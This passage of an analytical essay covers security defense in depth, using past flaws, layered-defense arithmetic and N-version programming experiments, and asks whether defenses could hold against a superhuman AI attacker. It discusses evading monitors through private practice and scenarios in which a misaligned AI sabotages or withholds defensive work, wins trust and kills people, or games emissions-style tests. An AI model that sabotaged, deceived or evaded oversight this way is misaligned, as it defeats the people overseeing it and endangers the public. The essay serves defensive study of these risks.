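| Rowhammer | Unclear; Intel knew of the effect by 2012, two years before publication | Chip engineers, as a reliability problem | Reading memory never changes other data | Error correction; keeping outsiders' code off the machine | Several flips in one word | Ten years until exact counters entered the memory standard |
| Spectre and Meltdown | About 20 years | Jann Horn, with others close behind | Discarded work leaves no trace | Separate processes and memory tables | Leaks within a process, and later some between processes | Seven months for Meltdown; Spectre repairs still incomplete |
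| Broken encryption | 11 years for SIKE; since the methods began for the 2026 findings | Two mathematicians; researchers testing AI models | The underlying problem has no shortcut | A second algorithm; a replacement prepared in advance | Messages already recorded | SIKE never became a standard; two AI companies plan to switch by mid-2027 |
| SolarWinds and NotPetya | About eight months; minutes | FireEye; the victims | Signed updates are safe; spare copies won't all fail together | Blocked outgoing connections; one offline copy | Forged login tokens; every Windows machine within reach | Possibly over a year; five weeks to three months at Maersk |
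| DARPA's helicopter | Unknown | A hired red team, within an hour | Nobody can get in through suppliers' components | Compartments on a proved kernel | Jamming, stolen identities, false data through permitted channels | Four and a half years of redesign |
| Server firmware | 18 years | Google's AI system, then Anthropic's | Incoming error messages fit the space set aside | None in place; a memory-safe language would have limited the damage | Secure Boot relied on the faulty firmware | Five months to a fix in the code, then months more to reach machines |

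Designers built several of the useful defenses, including KAISER, Site Isolation and post-quantum encryption, for other purposes. They did not need to foresee the attacks, but they had all started work before the attacks became public.

### Four conditions for success

A boundary fails if an attack breaks an assumption it depends on. KAISER held against Meltdown, which needs the kernel's addresses to lead to real memory. Native Client failed against Rowhammer because an attacker could change the instructions in memory after it had checked them. KAISER did not stop Spectre, so a boundary that holds against one attack can still fail against another. An owner can therefore list the assumptions a boundary depends on, but cannot certify that it will stop every attack.

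Defenders also benefit when an attacker with a new way in still has to do something familiar afterwards. SUNBURST had to contact its operators, so an ordinary firewall rule could stop it before anyone knew the backdoor existed. A codebreaker who has recorded encrypted traffic needs no such step, because they can decrypt it on their own computers, where the victim has no firewall, log or alarm. Familiar steps also help defenders little if they happen too fast. NotPetya used known tools, but they did most of their damage before Maersk could disconnect its network.

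The owner must be able to survive the first loss. The rebuilt Little Bird could keep flying after losing its camera computer, whereas an attacker who reached the original's mission computer could crash the aircraft. Maersk also survived, but only with paper records, a lot of outside help and a directory that was spared because of a power cut.

Finally, the owner has to be able to install something better. Browser makers delivered post-quantum encryption in ordinary updates, but owners of memory chips mostly could not upgrade that way. *ARTA* (2026), a paper on Rowhammer defenses, dates the arrival of per-row counting in the DDR5 standard to April 2024, ten years after researchers published the flaw. According to *From Fleet to Lab* (2026), the feature is still optional and slows memory by 8.4 percent on average even without an attack. DDR5 modules that lack it may stay in use for another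 decade. *From Fleet to Lab* proposes using the memory controller to protect them, with no slowdown in normal use. But the controller is usually part of the processor, so many owners would probably have to replace the processor.

Firmware falls between these extremes. AIAIAI.FYI's *Google and Anthropic AI models find 18-year-old EDK II flaw* (2026) reports that the server maker HPE listed corrected versions dated about four weeks after the fix entered the shared code, while other machines still lacked them in December.

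These conditions come from six past cases, so they naturally fit those cases. A stricter test would be to use them to predict how a defense will do against the next flaw.

### The arithmetic of layers

Defense in depth looks very strong on paper because small chances of failure multiply. If each of three independent layers misses 10 percent of attacks, only one attack in a thousand gets past all three. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) uses the same 10 percent figure to explain why people want several safety techniques for AI, and then examines whether those techniques would fail together.

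In *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense*, Aljumaily, Abed and Alseelawi (2026) applied the multiplication to three simulated intrusion detectors. One detector alone caught 61.6 percent of attacks, and all three together caught 95.2 percent. But each detector also raised false alarms on 5 percent of harmless events, so at least one of the three did so on about 14 percent. Aljumaily and colleagues invented the detectors for the simulation and assumed they were independent, but acknowledge that real attacks often evade related layers at once.

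Suppose that 2 percent of attacks exploit an assumption all the layers share, and therefore defeat every layer at once. Each layer still misses 10 percent of the rest. The share that gets through *n* layers is then 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.1^*n*:

| Number of layers | No shared assumption | 2% of attacks defeat all layers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 11.8% |
| 2 | 1% | 2.98% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 2.10% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 2.01% |
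| 6 | 0.0001% | 2.00% |

With three layers, the shared assumption makes the defense about 21 times worse than simple multiplication predicts. Adding more layers of the same kind barely helps. Halving the shared part to 1 percent would cut the total to about 1.1 percent, which no number of extra layers could do. A designer with three layers should therefore spend any further money on finding out what they have in common.

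The shared part is hard to measure. To be 95 percent confident that fewer than 0.1 percent of attacks get through, testers would have to try about 3,000 attacks and see every one fail. Those attacks would also have to be typical of the ones to come, including kinds nobody has invented. For programs that must almost never fail, Butler and Finelli at NASA similarly concluded in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot establish that separately written versions fail independently.

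Expert estimates can be badly wrong as well. In September 2008 an electrical fault at the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, released several tonnes of helium into its tunnel. Sakharov (2026) recalls in *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* that the flow far exceeded the worst credible case in an earlier risk analysis.

### Many attempts, and attempts nobody sees

The arithmetic so far covers a single attack, but an attacker may try many times. An attacker who can make 1,000 independent attempts, each with a 0.1 percent chance of success, succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63 percent. The attempts have to be different, since repeating a method that a sound defense has already stopped gains nothing. With the shared assumption from the table, the attacker needs about 33 attempts for an even chance of success, compared with 693 without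 it.

Detection changes this dramatically. Suppose the defenders catch and stop the attacker after half of the failed attempts. If *p* is the chance that an attempt succeeds and *q* the chance that a failure ends the attack, the attacker's overall chance is

*p* / (1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)).

With *p* = 0.001 and *q* = 0.5, this is about 0.2 percent, because the attacker gets about two attempts on average. Even defenders who notice one failed attempt in a hundred would reduce the chance from 63 percent to about 9 percent. Monitoring that misses nearly everything can still be worth having, as long as catching the attacker once ends the attack. Much of the benefit disappears if the attacker can come back from another address under another name.

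The defender loses that benefit too if the attacker can practice in private. Someone who buys the same server, or downloads the same open-source code, can make the thousand attempts at home. Failures there don't alert the target, and the attacker approaches it only after finding a method that works. The chance of success returns to 63 percent, and 5,000 attempts raise it to more than 99 percent. The Anthropic model that found the firmware flaw worked from code anyone can read, and a mathematical attack on encryption needs no contact with the victim.

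Defenders keep the advantage where the attacker cannot accurately copy the system. The weak cells in a memory module differ from chip to chip, so an attacker who wants to flip a particular bit has to test that module itself. A copy of FireEye's software would not have shown the intruders that an employee would be asked about a new phone. Defenders therefore have reason to put some alarms and decoys where outsiders cannot study them, provided that the defense doesn't depend on secrecy alone.

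### Do separately written programs fail separately?

One way to get independent layers is to have different people build them. In *N-version programming*, several teams write a program from the same specification, and the system runs the versions side by side and takes a vote of their outputs. The Airbus A310 used two programs to control its slats and flaps, and disconnected the system if their outputs differed. The method assumes that programmers who work separately will make different mistakes.

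Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They had 27 students at two American universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile, and told them not to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment, and then ran on a million more.

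Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right more than 99 percent of the time. But in 1,255 of the million tests, two or more programs failed. Independent failures would have produced about 127 such tests, according to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). In two tests, eight programs failed.

About half of the faults involved more than one program. For example, to check whether three points lie on a straight line, several programmers tested for an angle of zero but forgot that the angle could also be 180 degrees. Students at different universities made the same mistakes, and Knight and Leveson did not think the specification was to blame. One explanation they offered is that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so people go wrong in the same places.

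Knight and Leveson had tested only one small problem, and they concluded only that N-version programming may add less reliability than the theory predicts. Some supporters of the method attacked the study anyway. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson complained that critics had described their work inaccurately.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment forty years later with 48 programs written by AI systems in three programming languages. Two or more programs failed together in 429 of a million tests, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently. Many of the programs calculated the circle that passes through three points when the task required the smallest circle that contains them. Using a different language or a different company's AI often did not prevent this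 mistake.

Voting still helped. An average program failed 387 tests, while an average group of three failed 131. Part of that gain comes from one very bad program, which accounts for more than half of all the individual failures and is easily outvoted. When two members of a group made the common mistake, they outvoted the third. The worst groups failed 419 tests, almost all of those in which programs failed together.

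Both experiments used random inputs, so they understate the danger of shared mistakes for security. In the 1986 experiment, about one random input in 800 triggered a shared failure, but an attacker who knows which inputs trigger it can choose one every time.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that defence in depth depends on its layers being independent. It also reports research showing that different AI models make more similar errors as they become more capable. If that continues, an owner who has one AI write the software, a second check it and a third watch it run may have fewer independent layers than it seems.

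Knight and Leveson suggested learning from hardware designers, who work out how components could fail together and change the design to prevent it, rather than leaving diversity to chance. Google and Cloudflare took a similar approach when they tested SIKE in a hybrid.

### Breaks that reach print, and the rest

The six cases are a biased sample. The public knows about them because somebody found a flaw and reported it. Researchers who spend a year failing to break a system usually have little to publish, and newspapers have no story. Suppose 200 teams each attack a different well-built system and four succeed. Readers see four papers about broken systems, even though 98 percent of the systems withstood the attack. Fogh's report that he had tried and failed to read kernel memory was unusual, and in his case the flaw did exist.

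Undiscovered attacks bias the record the other way, making systems look safer than they are. Each period in the comparison table ends when someone reported the flaw or made it public, but others may have known about it long before. The NSA kept the flaw behind EternalBlue secret for five years, and IBM's designers knew of differential cryptanalysis about sixteen years before outsiders published it. The table also omits flaws that are still hidden, which may include the oldest.

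Successful defenses also leave few traces. A firewall that stopped SUNBURST recorded only a refused connection, and until FireEye published its findings, nobody could have known that it had kept out Russian spies. Other general defenses may have stopped unforeseen attacks without their owners ever knowing.

The first reports on AI's ability to find flaws had a similar problem. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* says the announcement of Claude Mythos Preview came with "a barrage of hair-raising anecdotes". At the time, developers had fully patched fewer than 1 percent of the potential flaws the model had found, Tom's Hardware reported, and Anthropic could publicly discuss only about that share. The company's later running count is better evidence because it shows how many candidates outside reviewers checked and how many turned out to be real.

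Studies that report every attempt avoid part of this bias. The Rowhammer survey with USB sticks counted the computers on which nothing happened, and DARPA published its red team's failures as well as its early success. But these studies could include only attacks that somebody already knew how to try.

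## Does it matter how inventive the attacker is?

The attackers in the six cases were people, or AI systems that mostly used methods people already knew. One argument holds that such cases are a poor guide to a superhuman inventor. It goes like this:

1. Most real situations offer more possible moves than people can search, and people can rarely prove that a bad outcome is out of reach.
2. A stronger mind may know facts that people lack, and use them in ways people would not recognize as an attack.
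3. Every defense rests on assumptions, which its designers drew from what people knew at the time.
4. A superhuman inventor will therefore probably find a false assumption and get through.

All six cases support the claim that defenses rest on assumptions. The other claims are easier to dispute.

### Rich domains

The claim about possible moves comes from *Almost all real-world domains are rich*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work for which Yudkowsky wrote many of the entries on AI. Arbital calls a domain *rich*, relative to human intelligence, if its possible strategies are too many and too irregular for people to search for all the best ones, and if the known rules don't let people easily set firm limits on what can happen. Tic-tac-toe meets neither condition. It has fewer than 6,000 positions, so a patient person can work out perfect play, and a superhuman opponent can then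 do no better than draw.

A chess player in a real room can also win by means outside the rules of chess, such as bribing the referee, drugging the opponent or switching the pieces while the opponent looks away. Arbital calls an agent *cognitively uncontainable* if people cannot foresee all the strategies it might use. The entry proposes assuming at least a one-in-three chance that a superintelligence is uncontainable, unless its options are as narrow as reporting which mathematical statements have proofs. The entry does not derive the one-third figure, which expresses caution and is not an estimate from data.

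A program can find surprising strategies without being more intelligent than people. Researchers once had a program design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal, by random variation and selection. One of the resulting circuits was a radio that picked up a signal from a nearby computer, although the program had no information about radios. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* points out that even an AI less capable than a person overall can be unpredictable, because it searches where people have difficulty searching. Defenders therefore have to worry about attackers that search in unfamiliar ways as well as about more intelligent ones.

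An attacker needs an effect that can be controlled. It isn't enough that everything in the physical world affects everything else, which the argument from richness often relies on. Arbital's own counterexample is a pebble thrown on Earth, whose gravity pulls on the moon. Acting alone for a year, the pull of a 100-gram pebble would move the moon by about the width of an atomic nucleus, and nobody knows a way to use that. Rowhammer also starts with a tiny disturbance, but attackers can repeat it a hundred thousand times before the next memory refresh and learn which cells will flip.

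### Systems with nothing to find

Yudkowsky himself gave a good objection to the idea that a cleverer attacker always wins. In *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), he imagines a program that accepts one kilobyte of input, and supposes that 10^100 of the about 10^2400 possible inputs make it misbehave. Someone who tried a billion random inputs per second would not find one of these before the end of the universe, but an attacker who understands the program may be able to construct one. If no input makes the program misbehave, however, an attacker with an IQ of 160 has no advantage over one with an IQ of 140.

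An attacker's inventiveness matters most when a system has flaws that are hard to find, because almost anyone can exploit obvious flaws and nobody can break into a system that has none. The proofs about seL4 bring its software close to having no flaws, as long as the hardware behaves as the proofs assume.

Yudkowsky's dialogue also shows how to state a limit without guessing how clever the attacker is. Suppose a system gives each user a truly random password, chosen from 2^50 equally likely ones, so intelligence doesn't help anyone guess it. The system accepts one guess per second on each connection, and an attacker opens at most 300,000 connections and gives up within a month. That allows about 780 billion guesses, so the chance of hitting a particular password is about 0.07 percent.

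An inventive attacker would attack the assumptions instead. Systems normally store passwords in scrambled form, and someone who steals the file can test guesses on their own computer without the one-second wait. At a billion guesses per second, trying all 2^50 passwords would take 13 days. So the attacker's intelligence still matters, but only for making one of a few specific assumptions false, and the owner can check and strengthen each of them.

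The chance that at least one assumption fails depends on how many there are and how well people have tested them. Suppose a defense rests on 20 assumptions, and each has an independent 5 percent chance of failing against a particular attacker. The chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64 percent. With three such assumptions, it is 14 percent. A false assumption also matters only if the attacker can exploit it. In the Rowhammer dispute, both sides could agree that memory chips sometimes flip bits and still disagree about whether an attacker could use this against a small voting system that runs no outside code.

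### Facts the defender lacks

People watching the chess computer Deep Blue could not predict its moves. If they could have, they could have played as well as it did. But they could recognize checkmate when they saw it. Arbital describes a more worrying case, *strong uncontainability*, in which an agent has strategies that rely on facts people don't know. People shown such a strategy in full would not expect it to work until they learned those facts.

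Arbital's example is an air conditioner. Someone living a thousand years ago would have understood the problem of cooling a house and might have suggested running river water through it. An air conditioner heats a gas by compressing it, lets the heat escape outdoors, and then lets the gas expand, which makes it cold enough to cool the room. Without knowing how pressure affects temperature or how electricity can drive a compressor, that person could study an exact drawing of the machine and see no reason to think the machine would cool anything.

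Most of the attacks in the six cases were nothing like this. Specialists understood the attack on SIKE quickly enough to rewrite it within days. Meltdown came closer, since Fogh and his hosts in Graz doubted it would work. They were missing a fact about how Intel's processors behave, which experiments revealed within months. A strongly uncontainable attacker would have to rely on facts that defenders could not establish in time, even after seeing the plan.

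Supporters of the idea argue partly from history. People a thousand years ago had the same kind of brain as people today but could not have anticipated modern technology, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if the present generation were the first to know all the important laws of nature. Supporters also point to poorly understood domains such as human psychology, where discoveries about how to influence people have often been surprising. This matters for security because most systems have administrators with unrestricted access, whom an attacker could try to influence.

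Arbital also lists arguments on the other side. Chemistry is so well understood that no intelligence should be able to turn lead into gold with ordinary chemicals. Chemical reactions rearrange electrons but don't change the nucleus, which has 82 protons in lead and 79 in gold. The absence of any sign of alien civilizations is also weak evidence against undiscovered physics that allows travel faster than light, because such travel would make that absence even harder to explain.

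The chemistry example shows that a limit can be firm but narrow. The limit covers only chemical methods, and physicists have turned tiny amounts of lead into gold in particle accelerators by knocking protons out of the nucleus. The limit on password guessing is similarly narrow, because it does not cover an attacker who tricks the user into revealing the password. To be safe against every method, a defender would need a limit on the outcome itself, and such limits are much rarer.

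Strong uncontainability also varies between domains, according to Arbital. An agent that could outwit everyone in politics would still only draw at tic-tac-toe, provided it could not influence anything outside the game. Defenders can therefore try to make the part of the world an attacker can reach more like tic-tac-toe. Some researchers hope to control a question-answering AI this way, by restricting its outputs until people can understand all its options. But a system with very few options can do very little useful work.

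### Prediction and experiments take time

Some limits apply to any mind. *Superintelligence is not omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) discusses *chaotic* systems, in which small errors grow exponentially. If a forecast's error doubles every *T* days, it grows from *d* to *D*, the size at which the forecast is useless, in *T* × log₂(*D*/*d*) days. With a doubling time of two days, measurements a thousand times more precise would extend the forecast by only about 20 days. Weather forecasts are worse than historical averages after about ten days. Heninger and Johnson think parts of human behavior may be chaotic too, which would make people harder to manipulate.

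Commenters on their post replied that an agent can often steer a system without predicting it far ahead. A good pinball player keeps the ball where the flippers can control it and away from regions where its path becomes unpredictable. An attacker who can keep watching and correcting has the same advantage, but needs continued access to the system. Cutting that access therefore helps even against a very intelligent attacker. It helped against the Russians when firewalls blocked SUNBURST's connections. Defenders can also use randomness, because no attacker can plan around a choice it cannot predict. The refresh scheme that Kim and colleagues proposed against Rowhammer uses randomness in this way.

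Experiments also take time. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares warn in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superhuman AI would kill everyone, but the book's online supplement, *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, accepts that minds a thousand times faster might not produce technology a thousand times faster. It compares research to a trip with two hours of travel on horseback and one hour of shopping. A car ten times faster than the horse would cut the trip from three hours to an hour and twelve minutes, making it only two and a half times faster, and no vehicle could get it below an hour. The supplement adds that smarter minds would learn more from each experiment and run more at once, which would also reduce the time spent on experiments.

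People dispute how much a mind can learn from little data. In an earlier story, Yudkowsky wrote that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would think of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, as a hypothesis by the third frame. The blogger titotal objected that three pictures fit infinitely many physical laws and don't show whether gravity weakens with distance. A rough calculation supports the objection. At 30 frames per second, dropping the apple from one meter higher would change the distance it had fallen by the third frame by less than a hundred-millionth of a meter, far too little for a webcam to detect.

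Yudkowsky claimed only that the theory would be under consideration, and a mind that knew a lot of mathematics might well think of it. But an attacker needs more than a hypothesis. Someone who suspects that a memory chip has weak cells still has to find them.

*Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence* extends the objection to most skills, arguing that nobody gets good at most things without practice and that the necessary data often do not exist. It says simulations cannot supply what is missing, partly because AI researchers could not judge success at tasks they do not yet understand. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* argues that people have thought hard about how capable AI might become, but much less about how hard particular technologies are to develop. It proposes picking one technology at a time, making explicit assumptions about the AI, and working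 out what the development would take.

By that approach, breaking into computers looks like one of the easier cases for an AI, because attackers can often practice on a copy, where each test takes only moments. Limits on experiments therefore protect computers less than they protect, say, factories or farms, except where the attacker has to test on the real chip or employee.

### A frontier that defenders may not share

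The new classes of attack in the six cases built on published work, the shared map that Fogh described. Defenders could have read the same papers, which suggests that diligent ones can stay close behind an attacker, or even ahead.

In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) explain why this may stop being true. Writing from Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory, they point out that rival countries long relied on the same science and faced the same limits of talent and time, so Americans could estimate what an adversary might invent by looking at what their own researchers could do. AI may explore paths no person has considered, and no theory predicts what 100,000 AI agents working together on a supercomputer could discover. They conclude that the only way to know is to try, and want the national laboratories to do so on a large scale.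 That would bring their employer more work, but the problem they describe doesn't depend on their recommendation.

They also describe how cheap attempts could change research. Six mathematicians who each cost $20,000 a month might, at the very best, produce one promising idea for factoring large numbers in a year, for roughly a million dollars. AI could generate and test a thousand ideas for a few hundred dollars, or about 30 cents each. At that price, an AI idea is worth trying even if it is three million times less likely to succeed than the mathematicians' idea. This works only where ideas are cheap to test, as in factoring, where anyone can multiply the supposed factors and compare the result.

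An inventor could also get ahead using only published work. A study by Sourati and Evans, cited by Generous and colleagues, found that when the people who knew the different ideas behind an important material were several acquaintances apart, its discovery took more than 50 percent longer on average, and in some cases over a decade longer. An AI that has read about all of those ideas doesn't have to wait for the people to meet. But Kristin Lauter's experience with SIKE showed that reading widely isn't enough by itself.

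Researchers no longer share a common frontier when one inventor keeps its results secret and builds on them. Suppose an attack requires five new ideas in a row. If researchers publish each one, defenders learn of four before the attack exists. If a single AI finds all five in a week and publishes none, defenders see only the attack, if they detect it at all. The cryptographic findings of 2026 were a mild example, since Anthropic and OpenAI may have shared a frontier with each other but not with anyone outside. Past simultaneous discoveries are good evidence that human researchers tend to reach the same ideas at about the same time, but weak evidence about a faster inventor that works alone.

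### The security mindset

If defenders cannot count on thinking of every attack first, they need designs that depend less on their own cleverness. This requires a habit of thought that security engineers call the security mindset. In *The Security Mindset*, Schneier (2008) argues that engineers usually think about how to make a thing work, while security people think about how to make it fail. His example is a toy ant farm that came with a card for ordering live ants by mail. A friend was surprised that anyone could get ants by mail, but Schneier was more interested that the company would send them to any address a stranger wrote on the card.

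Engineers among his readers objected that good engineers always think about failure. Another reader replied that engineers mostly consider unintended failures, such as a flood weakening the ground under a building, while an intelligent adversary looks for the one combination of circumstances that would make the building collapse.

Yudkowsky divides this mindset into two skills. *Ordinary paranoia* means imagining attacks and blocking them. A programmer who worries that someone will steal the password file might encrypt it and hide the key elsewhere on the disk. Hiding seven keys in seven places would hardly be safer, because an attacker who can read the disk can get them all. The deeper skill is to look for mistaken assumptions in one's own reasoning and remove the need for them. The system can store only a *hash* of each password, a scrambled version that is easy to compute and very hard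 to reverse. It checks a login by scrambling what the user typed and comparing the result with the stored hash, so it has no stored passwords to hide.

Princeton CITP's *The Security Mindset and "Harmless Failures"* gives another example. Companies that didn't want replies to their e-mail used a made-up sender address at donotreply.com, a domain they did not own. Someone registered the domain and began receiving replies and returned messages, including bank statements and information about military bases in Iraq. The companies could have tried to imagine what might go to that address, but that works only if the defender is clever enough. Avoiding an address they did not control, because no good could come of using it, would have protected them even if they could not imagine the harm.

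That makes the deeper skill attractive against an attacker more intelligent than the defender, but it has drawbacks. In a second dialogue, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, Yudkowsky argues that nobody can add security to a finished product. Every part an attacker can reach has to be sound, so a secure system takes longer to build and does less. His example is OpenBSD, whose developers treat any crash as a sign that they have misunderstood their system. He says it offers less than a tenth of what the more popular Ubuntu does. Yet OpenBSD contained the 27-year-old flaw that Claude Mythos Preview found. The mindset reduces the number of false assumptions, but people who have it still make mistakes that a better searcher can find.

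### When the mindset misleads

Yudkowsky wants AI developers to think this way about AI itself. Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher who put the chance of an AI catastrophe at around 5 percent, objected in 2023 that intuitions from computer security are a bad guide to training AI. Machine learning tolerates changes that would ruin a security system. Researchers can swap neighboring layers of a language model with little loss of performance, but swapping two steps of a cryptographic protocol may make it useless.

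Quintin Pope argued mainly that training has no adversary. When a security filter blocks 99 percent of new attacks, attackers study it, adapt and soon get past it almost every time. But a training method that produces a well-behaved AI 99 percent of the time is close to a solution, because nothing in the training process is looking for ways to defeat it. He added that a parent who approached child-rearing with a security mindset would do it badly.

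One critic replied that although training isn't hostile, it may produce an AI that is. The critic argued that the developer's choice of goals and data determines whether this happens, and that most choices lead to a hostile AI, so developers need the mindset before they start. Quintin Pope agreed that a misaligned AI would be an adversary once it existed, but he thought developers should aim never to create one, and that this was easier than Yudkowsky believed.

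Other skeptics borrowed a rule from security researchers, who often refuse to believe a flaw exists until somebody demonstrates it. The rule filters out many false alarms, but it can't settle whether a superhuman inventor would be strongly uncontainable, because people can't demonstrate in advance a strategy that depends on facts they don't have. Supporters of the idea therefore can't show that such strategies exist, and have to argue from history and from how much remains unknown.

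If Quintin Pope's objection is correct, developers may never produce a hostile superhuman inventor by accident. But the proposed analogy with computer security concerns what would happen if one existed. His own example of the filter would then apply, with an attacker that adapts much faster than people do. The inventor also doesn't need hostile goals of its own, because a government or criminal group could direct an obedient AI to look for attacks.

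## Can a civilization be defended like a computer system?

In most of the cases so far, people outside the damaged system could help repair it. Deloitte and IBM sent thousands of people to Maersk, and cryptographers could design new algorithms on computers that still worked. A civilization under attack has nobody outside it to help with repairs. Its parts also depend on one another more than the parts of a well-designed network do, so a practice that protects a network may not protect a society.

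### Compartments joined by trade, power and data

Borders, quarantines, separate companies and regional power grids divide society into compartments, which sometimes keep harm from spreading. In August 2003 a failure that began in Ohio cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. Almost all of Quebec kept its power, because it exchanges electricity with its neighbors through converters that don't pass on such disturbances. Those converters would not stop an attacker who reached both grids through their control software.

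Most of society lacks even that much separation. A hospital needs electricity, the power station needs fuel, the fuel company needs a working payment system, and the payment system needs electricity. Cutting these links would stop an attacker, but it would also shut down the hospital. Software designers can tightly restrict how compartments interact without losing much, but an economy owes much of its wealth to extensive exchange between its parts.

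AI is adding new links between systems. *Load-Bearing*, a Carnegie Endowment paper (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026), warns that American critical infrastructure is coming to depend on AI for its core functions faster than people can guard against the risks. If a hundred utilities rely on the same few models, one flaw in a model could affect all of them at once. Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, has a similar worry about physical security. *My response to AI 2027* (Buterin, 2025) argues that local police and defense forces can resist a hostile AI only if it does not control them all, and warns against letting every government depend on one supplier.

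Least privilege carries over more easily. Constitutions divide powers among offices, and many companies require two signatures for a large payment. These rules limit what one dishonest official can do. They work equally well if an AI has deceived or bribed the official, and nobody has to foresee how. But they fail if both signatories let the same AI system decide what to sign.

### Expelling an intruder without a trusted base

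Defenders who assume an intruder is already inside still need something the intruder doesn't control. Maersk had one clean copy of its directory, and FireEye could ask an employee whether a newly registered phone was theirs. Societies have auditors, courts, journalists and counterintelligence services, which can catch spies and swindlers because most of their staff are honest and well informed. An AI that could change what most people believe would directly attack the trusted people these institutions depend on.

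Buterin accepts that his defenses would fail if a hostile AI controlled information so thoroughly that nobody wanted to defend themselves. He proposes a more fragmented media landscape, and AI that runs on each person's own device and is loyal to that person. A superhuman persuader would then face a person whose AI analyzer is only slightly less capable.

He was responding to *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others. In one of its endings, a misaligned AI wins the trust of companies and governments, then kills almost everyone with biological weapons in 2030. In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2025) objected that in this ending nobody learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone. In the same discussion, Abram Demski pointed out that all the best AIs in the scenario are allied. If people asked them for a defense that threatened their plans, they could fail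 to produce it or supply a poor version. People would then be like SolarWinds' customers, who received the intruder's code from the supplier they relied on.

Tom Davidson suggested that a company could test for such sabotage by asking its AI for the 50 most promising defensive technologies and separately asking human experts for 50. If the experts had a great idea that the AI had left out, the company would have some evidence that the AI was holding back. The test resembles SolarWinds' comparison of separate builds, but it can reveal only omissions that human experts can notice. Kokotajlo expected the AI to run many impressive projects and skip those that would stop it. He thought a few employees might conclude that it was hostile, but they would not convince enough of their colleagues.

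People could also keep the ability to turn AI systems off. *Into the next generation of digital protection* (*Telecommunications Policy*, 2025) recommends using "good-actor AI" against bad-actor AI, setting standards for redundancy and recovery, and keeping a kill switch under human control. A kill switch can stop an attack that nobody understands, but its operators have to realize that something is wrong, and the switch has to reach every machine running the AI. The more infrastructure depends on AI, the more damage shutting it off does.

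### Patching laws, institutions and people

A patch is useful only if somebody can change the system quickly. Bruce Schneier has argued since 2021 that slow change will be a problem for laws and institutions. He defines a hack as something a system permits but its designers neither expected nor wanted. By this definition, tax loopholes are vulnerabilities and tax avoidance schemes are exploits.

In *AI Doesn't Have to Go Rogue to Break the World*, Schneier (2026) expects AI to find hacks in tax law, finance and politics. Someone may ask for them, or an AI may find one on its own while pursuing another goal. He considers the second case worse because people might never find out. Volkswagen's engineers programmed cars to behave differently during emissions tests, and the cheat went undetected for years. An AI told to maximize engine performance while passing the tests might invent the same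 trick, and its owners, unaware of it, would be pleased with the result.

*The Coming AI Hackers*, Schneier's 2021 report for Harvard's Belfer Center, describes the change as one of speed, scale and scope. In a talk with the same title, he added that institutions repair themselves at human speed, which "won't nearly be enough". Software makers can release a patch soon after they learn of a flaw, but he notes in *Hacking the Tax Code* that passing any tax legislation is a big deal. If an AI found one profitable loophole a day and a legislature closed ten a year, 355 would still be open after the first year, a worse ratio than the repair backlog in open-source software.

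Schneier wants fast, inclusive, transparent and agile ways of changing rules, though he isn't sure how they would work, according to Harvard Magazine's *Prepare for AI Hackers* (2023). Lawmakers could also use AI to search a bill for loopholes before it takes effect, much as programmers test code before release. This would help most if their models were as good as those later used to exploit the law.

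But if laws can be changed quickly, bad ones can be passed quickly too. Schneier gives the example of the 2017 US tax law, which included a special break for oil and gas investment partnerships. He calls this a hack of the process that writes the laws. Vetoes, second readings and court challenges slow down malicious changes as well as honest repairs.

Nobody can issue an update that makes people immune to flattery, fear or a familiar voice. Organizations can much more easily change people's surroundings so that less depends on individual judgment. If a bank always calls customers back on a number it already has before sending a large sum, its employees don't have to recognize a faked voice. Changing people's surroundings can also protect them from disease. A vaccine protects against a disease that somebody has already identified, but an air filter removes particles whether or not anyone knows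 what they carry.

### Recovery from an attacker who continues

Societies have backups of a kind, including food stores, paper records, spare parts and people who can still run equipment by hand. These can restore services after an attack, but they can't bring back the people it killed. Maersk's recovery also depended on NotPetya being a fixed program that did not adapt. An intelligent attacker can watch the repairs, destroy the spare parts and attack again as soon as services return.

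*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) describes a three-step cycle through which society can adapt, and treats resilience as the ability to carry it out. The cycle helps only if society survives each round and has time to finish repairs before the next.

### Learning from failure

Yudkowsky and Soares think society may not survive the first attack by a superhuman AI. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, their book argues that building superhuman AI would by default mean losing control of it, which would threaten humanity's survival. While AI is too weak to defeat humanity, developers can watch their methods fail and improve them. Once AI is strong enough to defeat humanity, the methods have to work the first time, in conditions nobody could safely test. A commenter on *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* calls this the point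 where "failure kills the observer", and adds that gradual progress doesn't remove the difficulty, because methods developed before that point still have to work after it.

Developers are much more likely to find a defense that works if they can survive a failure and try a new approach. If each attempt has an independent 30 percent chance of failing, the chance that five attempts all fail is about 0.24 percent.

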